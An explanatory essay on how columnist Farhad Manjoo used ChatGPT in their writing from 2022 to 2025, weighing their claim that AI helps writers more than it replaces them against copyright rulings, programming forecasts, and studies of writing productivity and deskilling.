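# Farhad Manjoo on generative AI and the work of writing

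## How Manjoo came to write with chatbots

Farhad Manjoo is an American journalist who has spent most of their career writing about technology. (Manjoo uses the pronoun "they".) Their family emigrated from South Africa to Southern California in the late 1980s, and after graduating from Cornell University in 2000 they worked for Wired News and Salon. In 2008 they joined the online magazine Slate, where they wrote a twice-weekly technology column, and in 2013 they left for The Wall Street Journal. The New York Times hired them in January 2014. They wrote the paper's technology column, State of the Art, before becoming an opinion columnist in 2018, according to their Podpage biography. They wrote their columns on AI and writing at the Times, which they left in 2023. The following year they returned to Slate with r/Farhad, which Slate introduced as an occasional column about Reddit communities.

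Two of those columns, both from 2023, are about how generative AI affects people who write or make art for a living. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or code in response to a request. In April Manjoo described using ChatGPT in their own job. In August they argued that AI would help writers and artists more than it would compete with them. Whether they were right depends on whether that help makes writers better or weaker, and on whether the software does work that writers would otherwise have been paid to do. Manjoo's own use of ChatGPT bears on both questions, and in 2023 they did a good deal less with it than some of their critics supposed.

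ChatGPT is a chatbot, a language model that people use by conversing with it. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text until it predicts well which word is likely to come next. The model can then write by adding one likely word after another. In December 2022, Manjoo explained the further step that turned such a model into ChatGPT. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind it, hired people to talk to the model and rate its replies, then used the ratings to adjust the model towards the kind of reply they rated well. Neither step gives the model a store of checked facts to draw on, so a chatbot can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. People in the field call these false sentences hallucinations.

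### Two columns before the habit

In July 2020, Manjoo wrote for the first time about a machine that could do their job. It was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that only a few hundred software developers could then use. In the column, which AzVision reprinted as *How do you know a machine didn't write this?* (2020), Manjoo is both charmed and rattled. They described an entrepreneur's service that turned a few bullet points into a full, polite email, and a satirist's mock interview in which Barack Obama explains why a buffet restaurant has banned him for life. Manjoo also passed on a warning from Janelle Shane of the blog AI Weirdness. Shane had given GPT-3 three sentences about whales, and could tell that the text it added was original because it was almost entirely wrong.

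The column opens with Manjoo joking that they have often prayed for a computer to take over. They compare the ideas they scrape out of their own brain to dandruff, wince at the comparison, and remark that a computer might have helped with it. The column ends with Manjoo imagining that a machine might soon force them into retirement, but most of what they later did with chatbots was closer to fixing a bad simile than to having a machine write the column.

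By December 2022 anyone could try ChatGPT, and Manjoo had been talking to it for a couple of weeks. They declined to be awed or afraid because they thought its potential for harm and for good was quite limited for the moment. For example, Manjoo asked how much water someone would have to drain from the largest of the Great Lakes to bring it down to the volume of the smallest. ChatGPT gave volumes of 2,902 cubic miles for Lake Superior and 393 for Lake Ontario. Ontario was the wrong lake, because it is the smallest by area but Lake Erie holds less water. Subtracting ChatGPT's own figures would still have given an answer of 2,509 cubic miles, but it replied that nobody could drain that much because Lake Superior was "already at its minimum volume". When Manjoo asked about using a pump, ChatGPT wrote a paragraph arguing that a pump cannot empty a lake.

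Tired of the chatbot's constant reminders that it might be mistaken, Manjoo asked it bluntly, "If I have to double-check everything you say, what utility do you provide?" ChatGPT replied with an apology and a reminder that users must verify what they read. Manjoo called this modesty ChatGPT's best feature. That seems generous, since the answers about Lake Superior had no modesty, and a warning that accompanies correct answers but not absurd ones doesn't help anyone decide what to check. But the question was a good one, and Manjoo's next column on the subject contained a better answer.

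### The April 2023 column, use by use

Manjoo's December column did not discuss their own writing, but four months later their habits had changed. In The New York Times' *ChatGPT Is Already Changing How I Do My Job* (2023), they described starting with trivial requests, such as recipes for broccoli and peas, and gradually coming to think of the chatbot "less as a dancing pony than as a workhorse". They compared the feeling to their first encounters with the iPhone, Google search and the internet itself. Manjoo wrote that none of these had changed anything overnight, but that it had been easy to imagine more and more people finding each one useful. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) highlighted the column's central image of a jetpack that is buggy and sometimes crashes, but on a good day shrinks hours of work to minutes.

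The chatbot use Manjoo praised most was word-finding, which means asking for a word or phrase that the writer cannot recall. Their example was the jetpack sentence, which Pro Rhetoric's *HackGPT, More Like* (2023) reproduces in full. In the first draft, a jetpack in working order "screams". Manjoo knew the verb was wrong. In the past they would have opened a thesaurus or suffered until the right one came. This time they pasted the whole paragraph into ChatGPT and asked for alternative verbs. The first suggestion was "soars", and Manjoo recognised it at once as the word they wanted.

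The episode is small, and Pro Rhetoric made fun of a Times columnist who needed software to get from "screams" to "soars", but it shows what the chatbot adds to a thesaurus. A thesaurus lists words related to a single word, without taking account of the sentence around it. "Soars" fits because the subject is a jetpack and the point is that things are going well, though it isn't really a synonym of "screams". The episode also answers Manjoo's question from December. A writer who can't recall a word can still recognise it, so checking the suggestion takes about a second and requires no trust in the machine.

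*ChatGPT Will Make Writers Lazy*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, lists the column's other uses for ChatGPT, with objections to each. One use is for writing transitions. A writer who has finished two sections of an article but can't find the paragraph that leads from the first to the second pastes both into ChatGPT and asks for ideas. Manjoo wrote that the proposed transition "probably won't be great", but that even a bad idea can get a stuck writer moving.

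Another use is the quick summary. When a court rules or a company reports its earnings, editors have to grasp the gist of a long document quickly to decide how to cover it. Manjoo's example came from Nicholas Carlson, then global editor in chief of the news site Insider. When prosecutors charged Donald Trump in New York, Carlson gave ChatGPT the charging documents and asked for a 300-word summary. He told Manjoo that he still wanted a reporter to read the whole indictment and understand it thoroughly, but in the first rush he only needed the big picture.

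Manjoo also said they could imagine other uses. An editor might ask a chatbot for headline ideas, an audio producer for questions to put to a podcast guest, and a reporter new to a subject for the names of five experts to call.

The Volokh Conspiracy post treats these uses alike, stating that Manjoo "uses ChatGPT to develop transitions" just as they use it to find words. The quoted passages don't support that. Manjoo writes "I" when describing the hunt for a verb, but the advice on transitions is in the second person, the summary is Carlson's, and the headlines, questions and experts are guesses about other people. On this evidence, the only demonstrable change ChatGPT had made to Manjoo's job by April 2023 was in how they looked for words. The column mostly suggests uses, so it isn't proof that a leading columnist had handed over large parts of their work.

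Many others in the media were experimenting too. The journalism institute Poynter (2023) cited an April survey of more than 300 US media workers in which about three in four had tried ChatGPT or a similar tool.

### Carlson's rule and what checking costs

For anything that involved facts, Manjoo borrowed Carlson's rule of treating ChatGPT as a semi-reliable source. Carlson suggested trusting it as one would trust "a blabbermouth blowhard at a bar three drinks in". Manjoo explained that a journalist has to check everything such a source says, since much of it may be nonsense, but that the source occasionally does know something.

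The memo Carlson had sent to Insider's staff that month was sterner. He forbade them to use ChatGPT to write sentences for articles or scripts, though he said this might change. He reported that he had checked the research it supplied for the memo and found some of it wrong, and he told staff that they could not trust generative AI "as a source of truth". He compared it to Wikipedia, as a place to start looking for better sources. He also warned that it might lift passages from other people's work, that its prose could be dull and generic, and that nobody should paste in sensitive material such as details of sources, since employees of AI companies can read the conversations.

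The rules in Carlson's memo would have allowed Manjoo to use a verb suggested by a chatbot. But only a pilot group of experienced journalists could paste in two sections and ask for a transition, and they were to rewrite the result until they were satisfied with it. Carlson had already used ChatGPT for two things that Manjoo only imagined, brainstorming headlines and preparing for a live interview, and he encouraged everyone on the staff to try the same.

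Defector's *Insider Boss To Employees* ridiculed the memo. The sports and culture site asked its readers to imagine a boss announcing a new hire named Bob, a serial plagiarist and habitual liar who has never written an interesting sentence. The boss recommends using Bob for every story, provided that everyone carefully checks and rewrites his work. The serious argument behind the joke is that, if the warnings about the tool are true, checking its output takes up whatever time it saves. Defector attributed the memo to senior managers having too little to do.

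Whether Defector is right depends on how much work checking takes, which varies enormously by task. Bob can suggest a useful verb even if he is dishonest. A list of five experts takes longer to verify, but a reporter who looks up each name will soon find out which people exist and know the subject. Summaries are harder, because the only way to fully check a summary of an indictment is to read the indictment, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Carlson got around this by using the summary to decide on coverage and leaving the article to a reporter who had read the document. That's sensible, but it works only if the reporter really does the reading. Journalists can also make serious mistakes in a rush without using a chatbot. As The Volokh Conspiracy post recalls, a few hurried to report the US Supreme Court's 2012 ruling in *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the challenge to the Affordable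 Care Act, and got it completely wrong.

### Two windows

Manjoo's use of the software grew after they left the Times. In OpenAI's *Writing with AI*, a guide from about September 2024, they still named word-finding as their top use, and wrote that ChatGPT had replaced their dictionaries, thesauruses and "wild-goose Google searches". It had become especially useful for analogies, where they often thought of one half but could not finish the other. They had also begun to talk through ideas with it before writing, and had experimented with showing it a few paragraphs for criticism, though they added that this was not the same as talking to an editor. The guide is promotional material for OpenAI's own product, and Jay Dixit notes in *ChatGPT for Writers* that he interviewed Manjoo for it.

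The fullest account dates from April 2025, when Manjoo demonstrated their routine on "How I AI", a podcast hosted by the product manager Claire Vo. By then Manjoo wrote with two windows open, one for the document and one for ChatGPT. According to the transcript, Metacast's *How this former NYT columnist uses ChatGPT to brainstorm ideas, do research* (2025), they described themselves as a habitual early adopter who had found the technology's first versions too poor at prose to help with writing. Vo's written version, *Farhad Manjoo's AI-Powered Writing Workflow for Research, Wordcraft, and Editing* (2025), differs slightly, presenting Manjoo as a sceptic who was won over by the technology.

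The largest change was in research. In December 2022 ChatGPT had no connection to the internet, and its knowledge stopped in late 2021. By 2025 it could search the web and put a link beside each statement. Manjoo demonstrated this with an invented assignment, a column arguing that Trump's tariffs were a good thing. They asked for commentary on the tariffs, especially anything favourable, and then asked whether anyone in the car industry had spoken about them. The results linked to Reuters, Business Insider and the Detroit Free Press. Manjoo said that when they were a weekly columnist, finding this material and working out what to write would have taken about half a day. They rated the software as perhaps 80 per cent as good as their research assistant at the Times, and added that it was always available and that nobody had to worry about hurting its feelings. The second request resembles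 one that Manjoo had only imagined in 2023, in which a reporter asks ChatGPT for experts to call.

By 2025 Manjoo had loosened their rule for trusting ChatGPT. In 2023 they had advised checking everything. In 2025 they said that using ChatGPT for this kind of research had been "really dodgy" before it included links, but that a writer can now click through to the source if something "seems off". Links make checking much easier, but a false statement doesn't always seem off.

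A German case shows how that can happen. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the Regional Court of Munich had issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above its search results. For some searches, the summaries had tied two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court found that the software had confused them with other companies that were shady, and had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. One injunction doesn't show how often this happens, and the product was Google's, not ChatGPT. Still, a journalist new to the subject would have had no reason to find the claim odd, and the links beside it would have made it look well supported. Carlson's rule would have caught the error, but a journalist who checked only what looked suspicious might well have missed it.

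Manjoo's use of chatbots to find words had grown into what the podcast called a "super-thesaurus". Manjoo showed Vo a sentence about a mayor who had ignored public outrage over a polluted lake and finally had to "pay the piper". They thought the phrase was a cliché and suspected that it didn't quite fit, so they asked the chatbot for a catchier metaphor about past actions catching up with a person. They liked one suggestion, "the devil came to collect", but rejected another about a storm that the mayor had been "whistling past", because nobody whistles past a storm. When they asked for a fix, the chatbot changed it to a storm that the mayor had been pretending wasn't coming, which they thought was much better.

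Manjoo also used ChatGPT to find single words. When they asked for alternatives to "outrage", it returned a list sorted by tone. Manjoo picked a word that appears in the automatic transcript as "Fuhrer" but must have been "furor". Then they deliberately tried a poor choice, "grief", and asked whether it worked. ChatGPT replied that grief suggests sorrow more than anger and offered some ways to rewrite the sentence. Manjoo reckoned that finding a word used to take three minutes and now took ten seconds. Both this figure and the half-day of research are untimed estimates offered in conversation.

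The experiment in the OpenAI guide had by now become a habit. Manjoo would write six or seven paragraphs, paste them into a chatbot, and ask whether they got to the argument quickly enough or had too much commentary in the way. Manjoo would then revise, write some more and repeat. No editor had ever done this for Manjoo, who wouldn't have called one about an unfinished draft. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, told the Boston radio station WBUR (2025) that he works in a similar order. He writes first, then asks the software for thirty versions of a sentence that isn't working, or tells it to play a naive reader and point out what is confusing.

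Manjoo wrote their paragraphs before the software commented on them, and often rejected its suggestions. They said they came to a piece with their own ideas of what to argue, though they also asked for a compelling place to start, which had once been the hardest part of an article. They didn't rely on ChatGPT to find flaws in the logic because they thought it couldn't. They were judging GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the models they used on the programme, which are both old by the standards of late 2026.

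Manjoo admitted wondering whether the result was still their own work, and decided it was because they thought over each suggestion before using it. They also conceded that AI replacing writers "could easily happen". When the chatbot suggested a bad idea, Manjoo said, they would tell it bluntly that the idea was stupid, which often worked. Sometimes the conversation went in circles and they had to do without the chatbot's help.

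## Manjoo's case that AI will help writers more than replace them

In August 2023, Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike, partly over AI, and news companies including the Times were considering how to protect their articles. Manjoo surveyed these disputes in a column headlined "A Creator (Me) Made a Masterpiece With A.I.", which Artdaily reprinted, and called their own position "meh". The masterpiece was presumably a picture of a cat smoking a pipe on a Civil War battlefield, which Manjoo describes asking the image generator Midjourney to make.

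Manjoo predicted that artists and creative industries would find AI "more a boon than a competitor". Manjoo reasoned that technologies that made art easier to produce had rarely stifled it, that most of what AI had made so far was mimicry, and that audiences care whether a person made the thing. They also thought that a machine that learns from published work does roughly what a human reader does, so AI companies owe writers nothing for training on their work. Manjoo agreed with Jason Zinoman, the Times's comedy critic, that competition from clever programs would push artists to imitate less and think harder about what makes their work human.

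Manjoo conceded that AI might undermine stock photography, the trade in generic pictures for websites and brochures. They also conceded that they would have a reason to object if a machine learned from their columns how to write something that could replace those columns. But "at the risk of hubris", they didn't think this likely in the foreseeable future. Much of the legal fight over AI since then has been about that possibility.

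### Synthesizers, cameras and wages

Manjoo's historical examples are accurate as far as they go. Synthesizers didn't eliminate the need for people who play instruments, and Auto-Tune, which corrects a singer's pitch, didn't make singing in tune obsolete. Painting survived photography, and professional photographers survived digital cameras. But an art can survive while many of the people who practice it lose work. A studio that buys a synthesizer can stop hiring a string section, even if people still play the violin elsewhere. Photography took most of the trade of the miniaturists, who painted small portraits for families to keep. Striking screenwriters already knew that people would keep writing films, and their concern was whether anyone would still pay for the work.

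The same history can be read more hopefully. An article in Lawfare, a site about law and security, argues that new media can enlarge the market for existing works and even make them more valuable, so courts shouldn't presume that a flood of AI content will do harm. That's a fair warning against confident predictions of ruin, but most of the money in a bigger market could still go to different people.

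ArtsJournal's *Old Laws, New Ghosts* (2026) argues that AI isn't just another tool, because creating with it costs almost nothing and this could hollow out a market in which artists already struggle. Manjoo's comparison of AI to a synthesizer works well for augmentation, where AI does part of a task and the person doing the job works faster or better, as in Manjoo's own hunt for a better verb. But a publisher who asks a chatbot for a whole article isn't using it as a musician uses an instrument, so the comparison works badly for replacement, where AI does work that a person would otherwise have been paid to do.

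Manjoo concedes more in their remark about stock photography than they seem to have noticed. They asked whether anyone would use AI to capture a wedding or document a war, and answered "Nope". That's right, because a wedding photographer sells a record of something that happened, which an image generator can't supply however good its pictures get. Creativity has little to do with it. Someone buying a stock photo of a handshake only needs it to look plausible and doesn't mind whose hands are in it. Writing divides in much the same way. A reporter who sat through a trial has something to sell that no chatbot has, while someone paid to produce 600 generic words about mortgages is in the stock photographer's position.

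### Mimicry

Manjoo wrote that computers by themselves "cannot yet and might never" produce truly groundbreaking creative work. The hedging makes this claim hard to refute, but also less reassuring. Their main example was ChatGPT's songs in the style of Taylor Swift, which they found impressive but soulless. They wrote that these songs would not go platinum or sell out stadiums. However, very few human songs do either, and most professional writers have never been asked to produce groundbreaking work.

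In 2024, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a reason to expect the mimicry to continue. In a passage that Willison quoted, Chiang proposed that art results from making a great many choices. Writing a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while writing a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred, and the program has to fill in the rest. By this count, Manjoo made eleven choices in prompting for the pipe-smoking cat. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, replied that AI art is real, though not revolutionary.

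Chiang's count of choices seems a decent measure of how much the person contributed. Manjoo's later habits score well on it, since a writer who turns down several metaphors and asks the AI to fix another is choosing all the time. But the count doesn't measure how good the finished page is, and the finished page is all a reader sees.

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared graduates of creative writing programmes with three leading AI models. Both groups wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and readers chose between them without knowing which was which. When the models had only a prompt to work from, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions, while ordinary readers were divided. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further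 on the complete works of one author at a time, and the experts now preferred its passages, by a wide margin on style and a smaller one on quality. The extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author.

The passages were short and the assignment was imitation, so Manjoo could reasonably reply that great mimicry is what they said AI could do. But readers liked the mimicry better, and the author's own books made the difference. That is very close to the situation in which Manjoo said they would have a reason to object.

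Outside the arts, the doubt about groundbreaking work has held up poorly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody has a comparable check for a novel, so progress in mathematics is a reason to stop taking comfort in "might never", but weaker evidence that a great AI novel is close.

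### "Who cares about a computer's opinion on anything?"

Manjoo called a creator's humanity "the ultimate trump card over the machines". This is the most persuasive part of the column, at least as it applies to columnists. Someone who reads Manjoo on AI wants to know what Manjoo thinks, so an equally well-argued piece with no particular person behind it isn't quite a substitute.

Much of what a newspaper sells is different. Few people buying a vacuum cleaner, for example, care whether the reviewer is human. When the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, four months after the column, one of its examples was Wirecutter, its product-review site. Ben Thompson quotes the passage in Stratechery's *The New York Times' AI Opportunity*, and found it more compelling than the idea that people would read the newspaper through ChatGPT. Someone who has already learned from a chatbot which cordless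 vacuum Wirecutter recommends, and why, has little reason to visit the site and click the links that earn the Times money. Thompson also saw a weakness in the complaint, because it accuses GPT-4 of inventing Wirecutter recommendations for office chairs, and a chatbot that makes up recommendations is a poor substitute for a site that tests the chairs.

Being human also helps a writer only if readers know the writer is human, and in the blind comparison readers didn't know. Manjoo themselves came to care about a computer's opinion in a modest way, and by 2025 were asking a chatbot whether their paragraphs got to the point quickly enough.

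### Payment for training

Manjoo did not think AI companies should compensate the people whose work they train on. Manjoo likes it when their own work informs or inspires human readers, and saw no reason to worry if it did the same for computers. They did object to direct copies. They also quoted Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who expected five to ten years of legal battles, and disclosed that Lemley represented Stability AI, an image-generator company that artists were suing.

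Unlike a language model, a human reader usually reads a copy that somebody paid for and can't turn what they've read into thousands of new books within days. American judges have had to consider both differences under the doctrine of fair use, which permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. They weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose rather than simply repeating the old one.

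In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, made a comparison very like Manjoo's in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit three authors had brought against Anthropic. He wrote that, "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", the models had trained on books to create something different, not to supplant them. IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic's Training of LLMs with Authors' Works 'Quintessentially Transformative'* (2025) quotes that sentence at the top. The summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* notes that the plaintiffs had not alleged that any of Claude's output infringed their books. Alsup reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well might also produce an explosion of competing works, and that copyright law isn't concerned with that kind of competition.

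Anthropic still had to pay because of how it got the books. Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* describes the company downloading at least five million copies from one pirate library and at least two million from another. He held that this was wrongful even though the training was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. That is about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). None of this contradicts Manjoo, since a person who pirated seven million books would also be liable.

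Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, also ruled for the AI company, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he thought the comparison with schoolchildren was a bad one. He objected that teaching children to write is not remotely like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He called the resulting harm market dilution, which the sheer number of AI books can cause even if none of them copies a line from a human one. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarises him as finding dilution "highly relevant" but inadequately argued by the authors, who therefore lost. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) reported that he added, in an aside without legal force, that training on copyrighted works would probably be illegal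 in most cases for this reason.

Manjoo's column contains both judges' positions. Alsup accepted the comparison with a human reader, while Chhabria took up Manjoo's concession that a substitute would be a reason to object. If Chhabria is right, Manjoo's "no" on payment depends almost entirely on their guess that substitutes were unlikely. According to Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025), neither judge would count the loss of potential fees for permission to train as harm to the market, which favours AI companies.

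No appeals court has settled the matter for generative AI. In June 2026 the writers who lost to Meta, among them Ta-Nehisi Coates, asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, as MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reported. The first appellate ruling on AI training came that September, in a case about a different kind of software. Ross Intelligence had trained a search tool for lawyers on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points in a judgment, and had advertised the tool as a rival to Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that this was not fair use, since Ross meant to compete directly and used the material for a very similar purpose. She also stressed that the tool wrote nothing new and only returned passages from existing judgments.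 It's unclear how far her reasoning applies to chatbots, but it suggests that a company that trains software on a work and then sells a substitute for it will have a weak claim to fair use.

In the case closest to Manjoo, the Times and OpenAI were still waiting in November 2026 for Judge Sidney Stein in New York to rule on fair use. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outsiders. Of these, 29 support the newspapers and authors, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 support neither. At least 44 discuss market dilution. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that, as the models improved, genre novelists would worry more about being replaced on Amazon. On the other side, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels,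 has no right to stop readers from buying other writers' romances. Kang's organisation, Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition".

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US government has taken OpenAI's side. Rijo also describes a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, arguing that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably isn't. Manjoo's comparison with a well-read human doesn't cover fetching and reproducing pages, which is closer to photocopying than to inspiration. By 2025, Manjoo had come to depend on that feature for research.

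Even a victory for the Times might do little for its writers. Doctorow, in *Rewriting copyright law to combat AI won't protect creators*, argues that a new right to refuse training wouldn't protect creative workers' pay or jobs, because large companies already hold the copyrights and use their contracts to take more. The Times, not Manjoo, would presumably collect any fee for training on Manjoo's columns. This is a better argument for Manjoo's "no" than the one Manjoo gave. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, go further and argue that copyright exists to encourage new work and was never meant as a welfare scheme for artists. If that is right, a writer who loses income to AI will have to look for help outside copyright law.

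### The programmers got a different forecast

Two months before the "masterpiece" column, Manjoo made a much bolder prediction about programming. Manjoo (2023), in *It's the End of Computer Programming as We Know It*, expected AI to turn it from "a rarefied, highly compensated occupation" into a skill that people in many fields could easily pick up. Manjoo had learned some BASIC as a child on a Sinclair ZX Spectrum and briefly considered coding for a living. They had always thought it backward that people had to learn the machine's language. Programming languages had been moving closer to human ones for decades, and AI might be the last step, letting people simply tell the computer what to do. Manjoo wrote that this wouldn't necessarily be terrible for programmers but would be "great for the rest of us".

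In June, Manjoo foresaw the end of programming as people knew it, but the evidence was no stronger than it was in August, when he said "meh" to software that wrote like an imitator. Google's DeepMind had reported that its AlphaCode system performed about as well as a novice with a few months to a year of training. In a GitHub survey of 2,000 programmers, 88 per cent said the company's coding assistant made them more productive, but GitHub sells the assistant. Google measured its own programmers and found that AI cut the time for each round of coding by just 6 per cent.

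Manjoo had some reason to treat writing differently from programming. People value a program for what it does, and almost nobody cares who wrote it, but readers may care a good deal who wrote a column. That protects only writing that people read for its author. A company that needs a product description is in the same position as Manjoo when they need a bit of code. It wants the result without paying a specialist, and it would also think the change was great. Manjoo described programming as a customer and writing as a producer, which probably explains some of the difference in tone.

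A better reason, which Manjoo didn't give, is that a computer can test code. Willison (2026), in *Coding After Coders*, discusses Clive Thompson's New York Times Magazine report of the same name. The report's subtitle repeats Manjoo's headline almost word for word. Thompson explains that developers can order AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, to run their code and see whether it works. "I feel like programmers have it easy", Willison told Thompson. No automatic test will catch the invented cases in a legal brief, and journalists have no such test either.

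By March 2026, when Thompson's report appeared, Manjoo's forecast had held up well as a description of the work. Thompson spoke to more than 70 developers, many of them at companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, and found that agents were writing software that people used to write by hand. The forecast about the occupation is harder to judge. The developers were mostly optimistic, and the report raises the possibility of a Jevons paradox, in which something becomes so cheap that people use far more of it in total. But people who still hold good jobs at large technology companies aren't the people most likely to report that jobs are disappearing. One Apple engineer told Thompson that having the computer do the coding takes away the fun and fulfilment, and asked not to be named for fear of trouble at work. Willison took this as a sign that other developers may be keeping similar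 doubts to themselves.

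## Whether chatbot help makes writers better or weaker

A post on The Volokh Conspiracy doesn't deny that ChatGPT could save Manjoo time, but its concern is that writers get their practice during that time. It argues that writing "is like a muscle" and that people who stop hunting for words, building transitions and digesting documents will get worse at all three. Its author can spend an hour on one word in the opening sentence of a prominent op-ed, considering the word's length and sound, whether it appears elsewhere in the piece and whether readers will understand it. An interviewer who works from a chatbot's questions will be slower to think of a follow-up. A reporter who has watched the Supreme Court for decades may notice something on a quick read of a ruling that a chatbot's summary leaves out.

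Manjoo compared ChatGPT to an always-available editor. The author rejects this comparison because an editor normally sees a piece only after the writer has done the work, and nobody sends an editor a half-formed essay to ask which words to use.

Manjoo's history complicates the argument. Manjoo has typed since early childhood and admits to having poor handwriting, spelling badly and being unable to find anything in a library. A fifth-grade teacher insisted on handwritten papers, wrongly predicting that adults wouldn't always be able to type. Manjoo never developed these skills and has "managed okay".

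Deskilling, the loss of an ability because a tool now exercises it, does harm only if the writer still needs the ability when the tool is there. A spellchecker does nearly all the work of spelling, but a writer who asks a chatbot for verbs still has to know that "soars" is right and "screams" is wrong. If writers acquire that judgement by spending years hunting for words, then Manjoo, who had been a professional writer for more than two decades, could safely stop hunting, but a 20-year-old perhaps couldn't. That seems to be the best version of the muscle argument, and it applies much more strongly to students than to Manjoo.

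In a post, Pro Rhetoric, which addresses speechwriters, argues instead that ChatGPT has so far helped only terrible writers, and that Manjoo was praising it for remedial help. Pro Rhetoric concedes that AI might one day make semi-competent writers more competent, but asks for "even one powerful example" of it helping a serious writer.

Manjoo's column suggests a partial reply to both. Manjoo asked ChatGPT for options and chose among them, and had noticed that "screams" was wrong before opening it. They also expected its transitions to be poor, but valued them because even a bad idea can end a block. A stuck writer who rejects a bad transition and then writes a good one has still done the writing. But the muscle argument is about effects over years, which Manjoo's examples can't settle.

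### Better pages

Early experiments measured the text people produced with a chatbot more than any change in their own writing ability. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails. Everyone did one task unaided, and then half could use ChatGPT for a second. The people with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time, and evaluators rated their work 18 per cent higher. The weakest writers gained most in quality, which narrowed the gap between them and the best. Most of those who used ChatGPT had it draft the text and changed little or nothing, so the experiment shows that ChatGPT could write a decent press release in 2023, but not much about how it affects people who write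 their own paragraphs and ask it for a verb.

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested a use of AI closer to Manjoo's. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group had no help, a second could ask GPT-4 for one brief story idea, and a third could ask for up to five, but everyone had to write the story themselves. Readers rated the stories from the five-idea group about 8 per cent more novel than those written without help. Again the gains went mostly to the less creative writers, while those who had scored highest on a creativity test beforehand gained almost nothing.

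Both results support part of Pro Rhetoric's argument. But the stronger writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment also benefited, because they worked faster without losing quality. Manjoo had also claimed mainly that using chatbots to find words saved time.

Software can also improve a text that people have written themselves. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) describes a field experiment on an online labour market, in which jobseekers put their own draft profiles into a program that helped them correct errors. Over a month they were 8 per cent more likely to get a job than jobseekers without it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) covers 5 million cover letters on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, which introduced a tool in April 2023 that drafted whole letters. The paper reports that letters became much better tailored to the job after the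 tool was introduced. But none of these experiments took the software away afterwards to see how well people wrote without it.

### The writer without the tool

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recruited 54 people, most of them students, from five universities around Boston and split them into three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and the last with no tools. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, while a headset recorded electrical activity in their brains. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT group also had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how much signals from different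 parts of the brain influence one another.

It's hardly surprising that people can't quote what they didn't write, and by the third session the ChatGPT group was mostly copying and pasting with minimal editing. Participants could use the chatbot however they liked, and one reported asking it about structure instead of copying its text. But the researchers didn't separate coming up with ideas from drafting, so their averages mainly reflect people who had the AI draft an essay under a time limit.

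Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, and the researchers switched their conditions without warning. The former ChatGPT users wrote alone, on a topic they had already written about. They showed weaker brain connectivity and reused some of ChatGPT's vocabulary, yet teachers and an AI judge scored their essays highly. The people who had been writing alone got ChatGPT. They asked it for more information, remembered their essays well, and showed more connectivity than the ChatGPT group had in its three sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that using AI after writing without it engages more of the brain. That is encouraging for Manjoo, who writes first and consults a chatbot afterwards, but the finding is based on a few people returning to a familiar topic.

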